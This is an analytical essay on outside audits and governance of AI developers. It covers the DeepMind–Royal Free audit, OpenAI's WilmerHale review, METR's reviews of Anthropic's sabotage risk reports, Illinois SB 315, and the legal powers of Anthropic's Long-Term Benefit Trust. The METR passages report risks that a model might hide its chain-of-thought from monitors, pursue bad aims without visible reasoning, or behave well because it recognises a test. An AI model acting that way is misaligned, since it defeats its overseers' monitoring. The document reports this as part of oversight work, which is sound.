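In July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had broken data protection law in its use of Streams, a DeepMind app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. The Royal Free's deal with DeepMind had given the company the data of 1.6 million people without their consent, according to IT Pro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. The Royal Free promised the ICO to establish a proper legal basis for future processing. *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018), written on DeepMind's behalf, explains that the Royal Free also agreed to commission an outside audit of its existing arrangements with DeepMind.

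The Royal Free hired the law firm Linklaters and published the firm's full report in June 2018. Linklaters concluded that the use of the Streams app was lawful but had room for improvement. The Royal Free emphasised the finding that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app and under the hospital's direction.

Computer Weekly contrasted this conclusion with the ICO's. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the ICO had judged the original deal, while Linklaters was auditing the arrangements in force at the time of its audit. But publication also revealed a real dispute about the law. Two months later, the ICO wrote to Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, to ask for her opinion of Linklaters' approach to patient confidentiality, and said it understood that her view "might be quite different" (*Common law duty of confidentiality*, 2018). The National Data Guardian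 (2018) replied within two weeks and welcomed the chance to revisit the question. The hospital had chosen the auditor, which was a weakness, but the ICO had required it to commission the audit, and other experts could examine the auditor's reasoning.

OpenAI's best-known review was much more secretive. After the board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, it asked two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee an inquiry. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews over three months, so it had access to much more than summaries.

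In March 2024, the directors' committee released only a summary to the public, rather than a report signed by WilmerHale. OpenAI also announced then that Altman and Greg Brockman would continue to lead the company. Taylor told reporters that the review had found a breakdown of trust between the previous board and the two men. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), he said that the board had acted in good faith and that its concerns had not been about product safety and security, the company's finances or its statements to customers or business partners. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) described the board as trying to close a tumultuous chapter.

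The phrase "breakdown of trust" could describe a personality clash or a board that had good reason to doubt its chief executive. Readers could not tell what evidence supported it or what standard WilmerHale had used to judge Altman's candour. Tasha McCauley's later testimony about the directors' doubts is compatible with the summary but far more informative. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board under the arrangement that brought Altman back, so they had an interest in showing that the arrangement was sound. They may have handled the inquiry impeccably, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

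DeepMind's panel for its health projects was a third model, a standing group of outside reviewers. Its first report appeared two days after the ICO's decision in July 2017. The panel agreed that the original agreement with the Royal Free lacked clarity but found no evidence of any breach of contract or data-sharing agreement. It was answering a different question from the ICO, which was concerned with the law, so readers could easily have mistaken the panel's finding for an acquittal. The panel also wrote that, "as far as we can ascertain", DeepMind did not share patient data with Google, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*.

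The panel published a lot of its evidence. Its first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017) linked to the hospital's data-processing and service agreements, security reviews and the panel's pledge with the company. The second (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) linked to agreements with four hospital groups. In November 2018, however, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and it closed the panel, whose members had no power to keep their jobs.

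### METR's access to Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to unredacted documents for several reviews of the company's arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail.

In August 2025, a small team at METR received a draft of Anthropic's report and its proposed redactions. Anthropic also shared an internal critique, sample data from its tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model Claude Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently hide a relevant ability. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could publish only the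 questions.

METR wanted to compare the answers with what employees knew, so it asked to interview staff who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence, but METR disclosed the number of interviews, so readers can take that into account.

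A follow-up question from METR led to a more important change in the report. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors search for signs of bad intentions. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. The original answer could have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who simply accepted the company's statements would have missed it.

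Anthropic and METR had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, under which Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that the review was to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions, and reported that Anthropic changed nothing. An auditor of governance documents would be safer with that limit on the review written into the contract.

METR also assessed how extensive Anthropic's redactions were, whether the public reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. An auditor could ask the same questions about a redacted trust agreement.

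METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. Its main disagreement was that the model might pursue bad aims "instinctively", without writing down reasoning that would reveal them. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the criticism.

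The disagreements were larger in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the model might recognise that it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring. It also criticised Anthropic for relying mainly on a small survey of employees to show the limits of what the model could do on its own. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

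METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and thought that some of the information in one of them could have been released with little downside. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions and dropped or softened some objections because of those answers. METR marks where this happened in its review and sometimes explains why, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have published each piece of information it supplied privately. Readers therefore sometimes have to trust that METR had a good reason to drop or soften an objection.

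METR published separate reviews of the February and March drafts of the Opus 4.6 report, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). It did the same in its May 2026 review of a section on the risks of automated AI research. This is a good way to deal with the misleadingly clean final report, because readers can see what the company changed after an outsider reviewed the draft.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said it had more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in previous engagements. But the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. That right lets a company remove the evidence that would have persuaded readers of a critical conclusion, even though it can't change the conclusion itself.

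Brundage and colleagues cite METR's earlier analysis of an unredacted Anthropic document as an example of work at AAL-1. They note that outside assessors generally cannot see how AI companies are governed. METR's reviews show that a company can let outsiders read sensitive documents and publish their disagreements. But METR assessed models and safeguards, not who could overrule Anthropic's directors or trustees.

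### What the laws and pledges cover

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year to check their compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks.

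The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the act, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power. The auditor must disclose its methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. It must explain, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed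 and why.

Whether this access extends to governance documents depends partly on what the company puts in its safety framework, which must describe "internal governance practices" that ensure the framework is carried out. If the framework says that a board committee approves risky releases, the auditor has a strong case for seeing the committee's mandate and some of its records. A trust that elects directors but does not appear in the framework could easily fall outside the audit. A company might therefore publicly describe its trust as an important safeguard but leave it out of the framework that the auditor checks.

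The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues say there are no universally accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The act also does not specify an assurance level, so two companies could comply with audits of very different depth. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The act gives state officials access to the report "with redactions", although it exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests.

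| Measure | What it provides | Does it cover governance documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory yearly audits from 2028 | Those relevant to the safety framework and internal controls |
| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | State-approved private bodies that certify AI models and applications | Only if a certifying body asks for them |
| California AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | A state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct | No, it regulates the auditors |
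| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Possibly the committee's mandate |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Only if their terms of access include them |

Neither Californian bill had created an audit requirement by July 2026, when Skadden described Illinois's requirement as unique. If AB 1405 became law, its public register could still help outsiders check who an auditor was.

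Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is not legally enforceable. The accord deals with governance more directly than most AI safety pledges because it includes a commitment to a board committee. But its description of the external auditor's job is broad enough that an auditor could meet it by checking only the controls that management operates. An outsider should ask each company whether its auditor may read the committee's mandate and minutes, and whether the auditor reports to the committee or to the chief executive.

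Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators who work alongside staff might notice that a written safety procedure isn't being followed, which an annual visitor could miss. They might still not learn who can dismiss a trustee, since the staff may not know.

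### Capture, cost and false comfort

Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may start to adopt its point of view, which is known as capture. Brundage and colleagues compare audits that companies commission themselves to the rubber-stamping in finance before the 2008 crisis. METR's published disagreements show that dependence on access does not always silence a reviewer, but outsiders cannot count the objections that reviewers chose not to raise. The field is also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on specialised safety evaluations of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in the companies.

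The money could instead come from insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues favour urgent research into these options but do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. For governance documents, a simpler partial remedy is for the trustees or an independent board committee to choose a firm that has never worked for the company. Corporate lawyers and accountants can do much of the work, so there are far more firms to choose from than there would be for a test of dangerous capabilities.

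Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company that just met the Illinois threshold 0.2% of its revenue, and a review of a few contracts should cost much less because it involves no model testing. Smaller developers could find even an AAL-1 audit a serious burden. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, is also $1 million, so the fine alone gives a company little financial reason to pay for a thorough audit. Confidential access also creates a security risk, since every additional reader could leak a document or have it stolen.

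The risk of false comfort is harder to dismiss. A company could advertise that it had passed an independent audit when the auditor had examined only one model, or had read a trust agreement without the contracts that weaken it. Brundage and colleagues would require reports to state their scope, assurance level and assumptions, and would have a conclusion withdrawn automatically if a key assumption failed. These rules help people who read the report, but many will see only the claim that the company passed.

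A company could also offer a confidential audit instead of publishing a document. That makes little sense for an amendment clause, which anyone could check directly if the company published it.

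## How corporate lawyers read the documents

An auditor who sees a trust agreement in confidence, or a journalist who downloads it as an exhibit, still has to interpret it. A corporate lawyer reads it with some suspicion. When one clause gives the trustees a power, the lawyer looks for every other clause, in any document, that could let someone else remove that power or make it useless.

### Five ways to defeat a power

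Lawyers start by listing everything the oversight body can do. Anthropic's trustees, for example, can elect and remove directors, request information and resources, receive advance notice of certain major actions, and choose their own successors. Each power should be listed separately, because a company may protect one much better than another. The certificate of incorporation might make the right to elect directors very hard to repeal, while the right to information depends on a contract that two signatories can amend.

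The lawyer then asks who could amend each power, remove the people who hold it, deny them information or money, dilute the power, or refuse to enforce it. The table applies these questions to the Trust's power to elect directors.

| Threat | What to look for | Position at Anthropic's listing |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Votes needed to change the certificate or Trust Agreement, or to dissolve the Trust | Dissolution reportedly needs all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders |
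| Removal | Trustees' terms, and who can dismiss them early | Trustees serve one year and elect their successors; the Trust Agreement should settle early dismissal |
| Starvation | Budget, access to lawyers, grounds for withholding papers | A broad right to information and resources, with exceptions |
| Dilution | Power to add board seats or to block the Trust's candidates | The Trust's directors must be a majority of authorised seats, but one of them needs a committee's consent |
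| Non-enforcement | Who can sue, and who pays | The company and some large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trustees' duties |

The right to enforce the trustees' duties does not help trustees whom the company ignores. They would have to sue the company themselves, possibly with money they had to request from it. A clause that lets them hire their own lawyers at the company's expense could therefore be more useful than a grander statement of their independence.

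Small administrative terms also matter. Morley and colleagues mention in a footnote that the Trust has an Administrative Trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under that state's law. A lawyer would check who appoints this institution and whether the other trustees need its signature for anything. A lawyer would also check the voting rule, because four trustees can split two against two, and four of the five seats were filled in late October 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

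### Why one document is never enough

Some of the most important rules do not appear in any of the company's documents. *Description of Capital Stock*, the law firm Cooley's model text for prospectuses, includes a reminder that Delaware law gives each class of shares a separate vote on certain amendments to the certificate. Section 242(b)(2) of the state's corporation law grants this vote when an amendment would harm the class's powers or special rights, even if the certificate gives the class no vote.

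The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so it appears to have a veto over any amendment that would take away its right to elect directors. Zach Stein-Perlman also read the 2024 certificate as giving the Trust a veto, and the statute makes that reading more plausible than he believed.

Stockholders could get around such a veto if the Trust Agreement requires the trustees to consent when enough stockholders ask, or lets stockholders replace trustees who refuse. Stein-Perlman called this kind of risk "Trust Agreement shenanigans" in AI Lab Watch.

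Anthropic could in principle also get around a Class T veto on amendments by merging into a new company whose certificate contained no Class T share. Delaware courts have long treated a merger as legally separate from an amendment, so a class that can veto an amendment may have no vote on a merger with the same effect. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred stockholders a vote on a merger that would have eliminated their rights, because their certificate covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, holders whose certificate lacked such words had no vote. It is therefore worth checking whether Anthropic's certificate contains similar words.

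A merger doesn't require a clause labelled "override" in the certificate or the Trust Agreement, so loops could have missed this route when searching before the listing.

### Where the documents are silent

Contracts cannot anticipate everything, so courts fill some of the gaps with fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. A director elected by the Trust owes these duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, and must balance the interests that a public benefit corporation serves. The trustees cannot tell the director how to vote.

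These duties can also stop people from misusing a power that the text gives them. In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas* (1988), a stockholder was trying to win a majority on a company's seven-member board. The directors enlarged the board to nine and filled the two new seats themselves, which the company's rules allowed. The Delaware Court of Chancery found the directors had acted in good faith but cancelled the change because its main purpose was to interfere with the stockholders' vote. If Anthropic's directors added seats to outnumber the Trust's choices, the trustees could cite this case even if no clause in the certificate covered the move.

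The founders' votes are harder to challenge, since stockholders may generally vote as they please. In a 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, a controlling stockholder removed two directors and changed the bylaws to block a plan to liquidate the company. The judge held that a controlling stockholder may not use such powers to harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence, but found that this intervention was justified. Founders who dissolved the Trust because they sincerely thought it was damaging Anthropic would have a good chance of passing that test.

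Documents can also weaken fiduciary duties. In Delaware, a limited liability company's operating agreement can eliminate its members' fiduciary duties to one another, although they must still perform the contract in good faith. Anthropic's founders hold their voting share through such a company. A trust agreement can excuse trustees from liability for almost anything short of wilful misconduct. This protection may help recruit good trustees, but it leaves little to enforce if they neglect the job.

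### Five classes of shares

Anthropic describes its own capital and governance structure as "novel" on the cover of its registration statement. It has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One vote per share; together, 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
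| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, with an exception for one seat | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most questions that stockholders decide, including the election of directors outside the Trust's group. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding together the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's board majority. The founders win most stockholder votes, while the Trust chooses directors, who vote on board decisions.

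Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1% voting share. Class N shares generally become Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a large sale by Amazon or Google would create many new votes. Those votes would dilute other Class A holders but not the founders.

On ordinary matters, a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times, so four people can decide a general vote. If no majority forms, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60% of the Class A votes support it, then 60% of the Class F votes also support it and the proposal passes with 60% of the total.

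### The seventh board seat

The Trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors on its own. Stockholders elect another three in a general vote, which the founders can win with the Class F share. The Trust also chooses the seventh director, but needs the nominating committee's consent. The founders are likely to control that committee, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

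If all seven directors took part, a board decision would need four votes, so the seventh director would decide a dispute between the Trust's three directors and the three the founders elected.

| Seventh seat | Trust's side | Founders' side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director sides with the Trust's three | 4 | 3 | The Trust's side wins |
| Director sides with the founders' three | 3 | 4 | The founders' side wins |
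| Empty | 3 | 3 | Tie |

If the seventh director sided with the founders, the Trust could not remove that person without the committee's consent. The seat would stay empty if the committee rejected every nominee. An empty seat would favour the founders on most questions if the chief executive kept the tie-breaking vote after the listing.

The trustees could therefore elect three directors who wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but they could not guarantee a fourth vote. NDTV Profit notes that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss him. Before the listing, it could have filled four seats with people willing to dismiss him. The founders have no guaranteed majority either, so each side would need the seventh director's vote in a serious dispute.

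The founders' control over the seat depends largely on who appoints the nominating committee. If an ordinary board majority can appoint it, the Trust's three directors and a sympathetic seventh director could replace the committee's members and end that control, unless the certificate reserves committee places for founders. The bylaws and the committee's mandate may be as important as the Trust Agreement.

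The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains how Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, can sit on the committee that chooses board candidates. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to make that choice, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. The Trust's board majority therefore legally allows a founder to help decide who fills the seat that majority depends on.

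### How the founders' share ends

The Class F share ends once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. Five founders would have to leave for that to happen. If three remained, two of them would be a majority and could cast 50.1% of the general vote.

How long Anthropic's Class F share lasts depends on who counts as a "continuing founder." Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share. If founders who retire from Anthropic still count, the share could last for decades. If the status ends with employment, the board could shorten the share's life by dismissing founders. Giving away stock is unlikely to end the Class F share soon, because founders can donate 98% of their shares and still have a say, according to Lichtenberg.

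Zvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That may be right in the long run, but directors will also move to three-year terms at that point, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Under section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders can remove directors on such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the certificate provides otherwise. If the certificate has no exception for the Trust, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who had merely disappointed them.

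Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone who does not share the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose and balance several interests, but only the company's usual stockholders would choose them.

### Who can dissolve the Trust

According to press accounts of the listing, dissolving the Trust requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders. The shareholder requirement might add no further obstacle, depending on which shares count towards the majority.

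Suppose first that the Class F share counts as it does in a general vote. If all seven founders agreed, they would cast its 50.1% of the vote. They also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares. Lichtenberg gives the Public Benefit Fund's holding as 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all and puts the founders' Class A holding at about 10%. If that holding also carried a tenth of the Class A votes, it would add about 5 points, for a total of about 55%. The founders could dissolve the Trust even if every other shareholder objected.

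If only Class A votes count, the founders would have at least a tenth of them, and more if much of the company's stock were in non-voting Class N shares. With a tenth, they would need about 44% of everyone else's votes. If Class N made up a quarter of the company, they would have about 13% of the Class A votes and need about 42% of the rest. Needing that many votes is a real obstacle, though investors who dislike the Trust might vote with the founders.

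Employees' Class E shares also carry votes on certain limited matters, which may include dissolution. If they do, and Class E votes separately, the founders have no say in that class's vote because they hold no Class E shares.

| Shares that count | Votes the seven founders have | Support they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Class F and Class A together | About 55% | None |
| Class A alone | About 10% to 13% | About 42% to 44% of the other Class A votes |
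| Class E as a separate class | None | More than half of the Class E votes |

The clause might also require both a general majority and a Class E majority. The founders would then meet the first requirement alone but still need the employees for the second. If Class E votes were only added to a common pool in which the founders still held 50.1%, the employees could not block anything.

Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees". This is evidence against the first case, since founders who could overrule the Trust alone would not need the employees. A separate Class E vote fits his reading best, but employees also own Class A shares, so the remark alone does not prove that such a vote exists. The certificate and the Trust Agreement, both of which Anthropic listed as exhibits, should contain the exact rule.

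Even a separate employee vote would not mean one vote per employee. Zvi reports that employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. In an invented example, three early employees have pledged 25 million shares between them, and 500 newer colleagues have pledged 40,000 each, or 20 million in all. If votes followed pledges exactly, the three could outvote the 500 with 56% of the vote. A lawyer would also ask whether dismissed employees keep their shares, because if they don't, management might be able to influence who votes.

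The size of the majority also matters. If Class F and Class A voted together, the founders would need about a third of the Class A votes, including their own, to reach a two-thirds threshold, and about 70% of them to reach 85%. "A majority of shareholders" could be a journalist's shorthand for any of these thresholds.

The requirement that the founders be unanimous raises a similar problem. If the rule literally requires all seven, one death could make dissolution impossible. If it requires only those who remain in Founder LLC, three people might eventually be enough. How well the rule is protected from change also depends on which document contains it. Under Section 242(b)(4) of Delaware's corporation law, changing an unusually high voting requirement in a certificate takes the same high vote. A requirement in Founder LLC's operating agreement would have only the protection that the agreement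 provides.

A unanimity requirement is a strong safeguard only if the founders think independently. If each had a 90% chance of supporting dissolution and decided independently, all seven would support it about 48% of the time. If they always voted the same way, the figure would be 90%. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion piece published after the listing, predicts that they will probably stay in "ideological lockstep" with Dario Amodei. They have remained together since leaving OpenAI, which gives the prediction some support, but a vote to abolish their own safeguard would be an unusually severe test of their unity.

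Before the listing, Morley and colleagues defended the override partly because it protected stockholders from the trustees. If the founders can now dissolve the Trust alone or with only the employees' help, outside investors can neither use the override nor block it, so that justification no longer applies.

### What the law professors disagree about

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, told DT Next that the changes before the listing had "watered down" the Trust's authority. He was referring partly to the committee's role in filling the seventh seat. But he did not think the changes "fundamentally change the governance of the company".

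Both judgements are defensible. The founders ran Anthropic before the listing, and stockholders could already override the Trust. But in a direct conflict, the difference between choosing four directors and three could decide who runs the company. Fried's first remark is therefore more useful for judging whether the trustees could stop the founders.

In the Associated Press report, Stavros Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, emphasised the limits of the Trust's position. He said trustees who disagree with management must go to the trouble of replacing directors, and "they may not be able to remove a majority". The seat numbers support his point. He also thought that investors' questions might make a publicly listed Anthropic as accountable as the rest of its structure does.

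Gadinis nevertheless saw value in the public benefit form. He argued that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer just because they distrusted him, whereas a public benefit corporation's board could weigh such concerns. Delaware boards have more freedom to reject an offer than his example suggests, but once they decide to sell a company for cash, they must normally seek the best price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors would be freer to accept a lower bid from a buyer they considered safer.

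Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argues that founders and employees, the coalition Zvi identified, could together neutralise the trustees. How serious this risk is depends on the dissolution clause. If employees have a separate vote, they could protect the Trust from the founders, but both groups own a great deal of Anthropic stock and could lose money from the same cautious decision. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2026) and Tallarita discussed the broader question of what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicted sharply with profit.

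Glenn Davis, who heads the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, said the founders were ultimately "accountable to themselves". His organisation objects to founders having far more votes than their financial stakes justify, whatever they do about AI safety. It planned to wait and see how the arrangement worked.

Anthropic's defenders reply that a stronger Trust could be dangerous. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. One difference is that Anthropic's trustees have to act through directors who must also consider stockholders' interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust's aim as giving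 directors the right incentives to balance profit and public benefit at especially consequential moments.

Some academic work supports a limit on the trustees' power. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* summarises a paper that compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let self-perpetuating independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. The decision led to boycotts and lawsuits, harmed investors, and ended with Unilever giving the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

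The paper treats OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman as a similar failure, and suggests that the danger may explain why Anthropic's designers gave a supermajority of investors a "kill switch" over the Trust. Two failures are a small sample, and the facts of the OpenAI case remain disputed. The argument also supports an emergency power for investors more clearly than one for the founders, whom the Trust may need to restrain.

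### How much each expert could know

Morley and colleagues helped draft the Trust's documents, so they knew terms that other scholars could not check. Two of them were partners at Wilson Sonsini, which Anthropic's registration statement lists as its counsel, so at least those two still had a relationship with Anthropic after their 2023 article. Noah Feldman of Harvard Law School would also not be a fully independent judge of the Trust's design, since the article credits him with close involvement in it.

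Until Anthropic published the exhibits in October 2026, outside scholars could judge the Trust's general design but not the private text of the Trust Agreement. An interview given after that date may still be based on the prospectus summary, which is much shorter than the contracts. A professor's comment that the Trust is weak is much more useful with a clause number, because another lawyer can then check the professor's interpretation.

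### What a legal opinion letter could certify

A company that wants to settle such questions could ask a law firm for an opinion letter. Banks often require one before a large loan, to confirm that the borrower has validly signed the contract and that a court would enforce it. A letter settling these governance questions would cover much more than the opinion about new shares that was filed with Anthropic's registration statement.

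For the fictional Northlake AI, a useful letter might contain these paragraphs:

> We have examined the documents in Schedule A. The Company has certified that they include every agreement that affects the election of its directors or the amendment or termination of the Trust. In our opinion, the Trust Agreement is a valid and binding obligation of the Company and the trustees, enforceable against them in accordance with its terms. In our opinion, stockholders with two thirds of the votes may terminate the Trust without the trustees' consent. Based on the shareholdings and voting agreements in Schedule B, the founders control enough votes to do so. We have assumed that all signatures are genuine and that Schedules A and B are complete. Bankruptcy law and general principles of equity may limit enforcement. Our opinion covers only Delaware law on the date of this letter. We express no opinion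 on whether any person will comply with their fiduciary duties.

The third paragraph is the most valuable because without it, Northlake could truthfully advertise that a law firm had found its trust valid and enforceable, even though the founders could still abolish it. A firm might resist including the vote count because the count depends on facts the company supplies, but the letter can state those facts as assumptions.

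The exceptions are normal in commercial practice, but they remove more certainty than a casual reader might expect. If an executive forgot to list a side agreement with an investor, the opinion could be legally careful and still be wrong. The exception for equity means a judge might refuse to enforce a clause that someone was using unfairly. An amendment signed the next day could make the whole letter obsolete.

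Anthropic could ask for similar statements on which shares count in a vote to dissolve the Trust, who controls the nominating committee, and whether a merger could eliminate the Class T share without the Trust's consent. Lawyers can answer these questions from the documents, but they cannot certify that the trustees are wise, that the founders would leave them alone, or that directors elected by the Trust would oppose a profitable but dangerous release.

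The company's usual firm could write the opinion letter. Lenders routinely accept opinions from a borrower's own lawyers, because a firm that signs a careless one risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. For a disputed override clause, a letter from a firm chosen by the trustees would be more convincing. Opinion letters normally restrict who may rely on them, often to their addressees. A published letter addressed only to Anthropic's board would let outsiders check the reasoning, but would probably give them no claim against the firm if the opinion was wrong.

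## Comparing written powers with conduct

Lawyers can establish that an oversight body has a power and that others would struggle to remove it. But the documents don't show whether the body uses the power; Anthropic's Trust Agreement, for example, would read the same if the trustees had never met. To find out, an outsider has to compare what the body did on particular dates with what its documents allowed it to do.

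### Evidence of use

| Evidence | Where an outsider might find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments made on schedule | Company announcements, lists of directors | The body may simply choose whomever management suggests |
| Seats left vacant | The same lists, compared over time | A slow search may be a careful one |
| Information received | Minutes, sworn testimony | Papers may arrive after the decision |
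| Questions raised | Minutes, correspondence | Management may answer politely and change nothing |
| Decisions delayed or reversed | Testimony, release dates, company statements | Management may have wanted the delay anyway |
| Resignations | Regulatory filings, personal statements | People often leave for unrelated reasons |

A count of vetoes does not reliably show whether a committee is strong. If managers expect a committee to refuse a risky release, they may never propose it, so a strong committee can go for years without a veto and have the same record as one that approves everything. Minutes and early drafts can help to tell them apart, because a strong committee's questions should lead to changes before the final vote. Most of the evidence outsiders can get is about who sits on a committee, and what the members did is usually recorded only in minutes that outsiders can't see.

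### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board clearly had the legal power to do this, as an ordinary company's board would, although TIME attributes the power to OpenAI's unusual structure, in which directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. The structure mattered more afterwards, because OpenAI's investors could not vote to replace the directors.

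Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had other kinds of leverage. Microsoft, the main investor, supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many held equity in the company, which was valued at more than $80 billion, so they had a financial motive as well as any loyalty to Altman. The directors could dismiss Altman by a majority vote, but they couldn't make the employees work for his successor. Altman returned after four days by Stokel-Walker's count and five by TIME's. Of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

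The directors did win some concessions. Altman returned without a board seat, which he regained in March 2024, and he accepted an inquiry, which became the WilmerHale review. Directors with no legal power would probably have got neither, but these directors had much less power in practice than the documents suggested.

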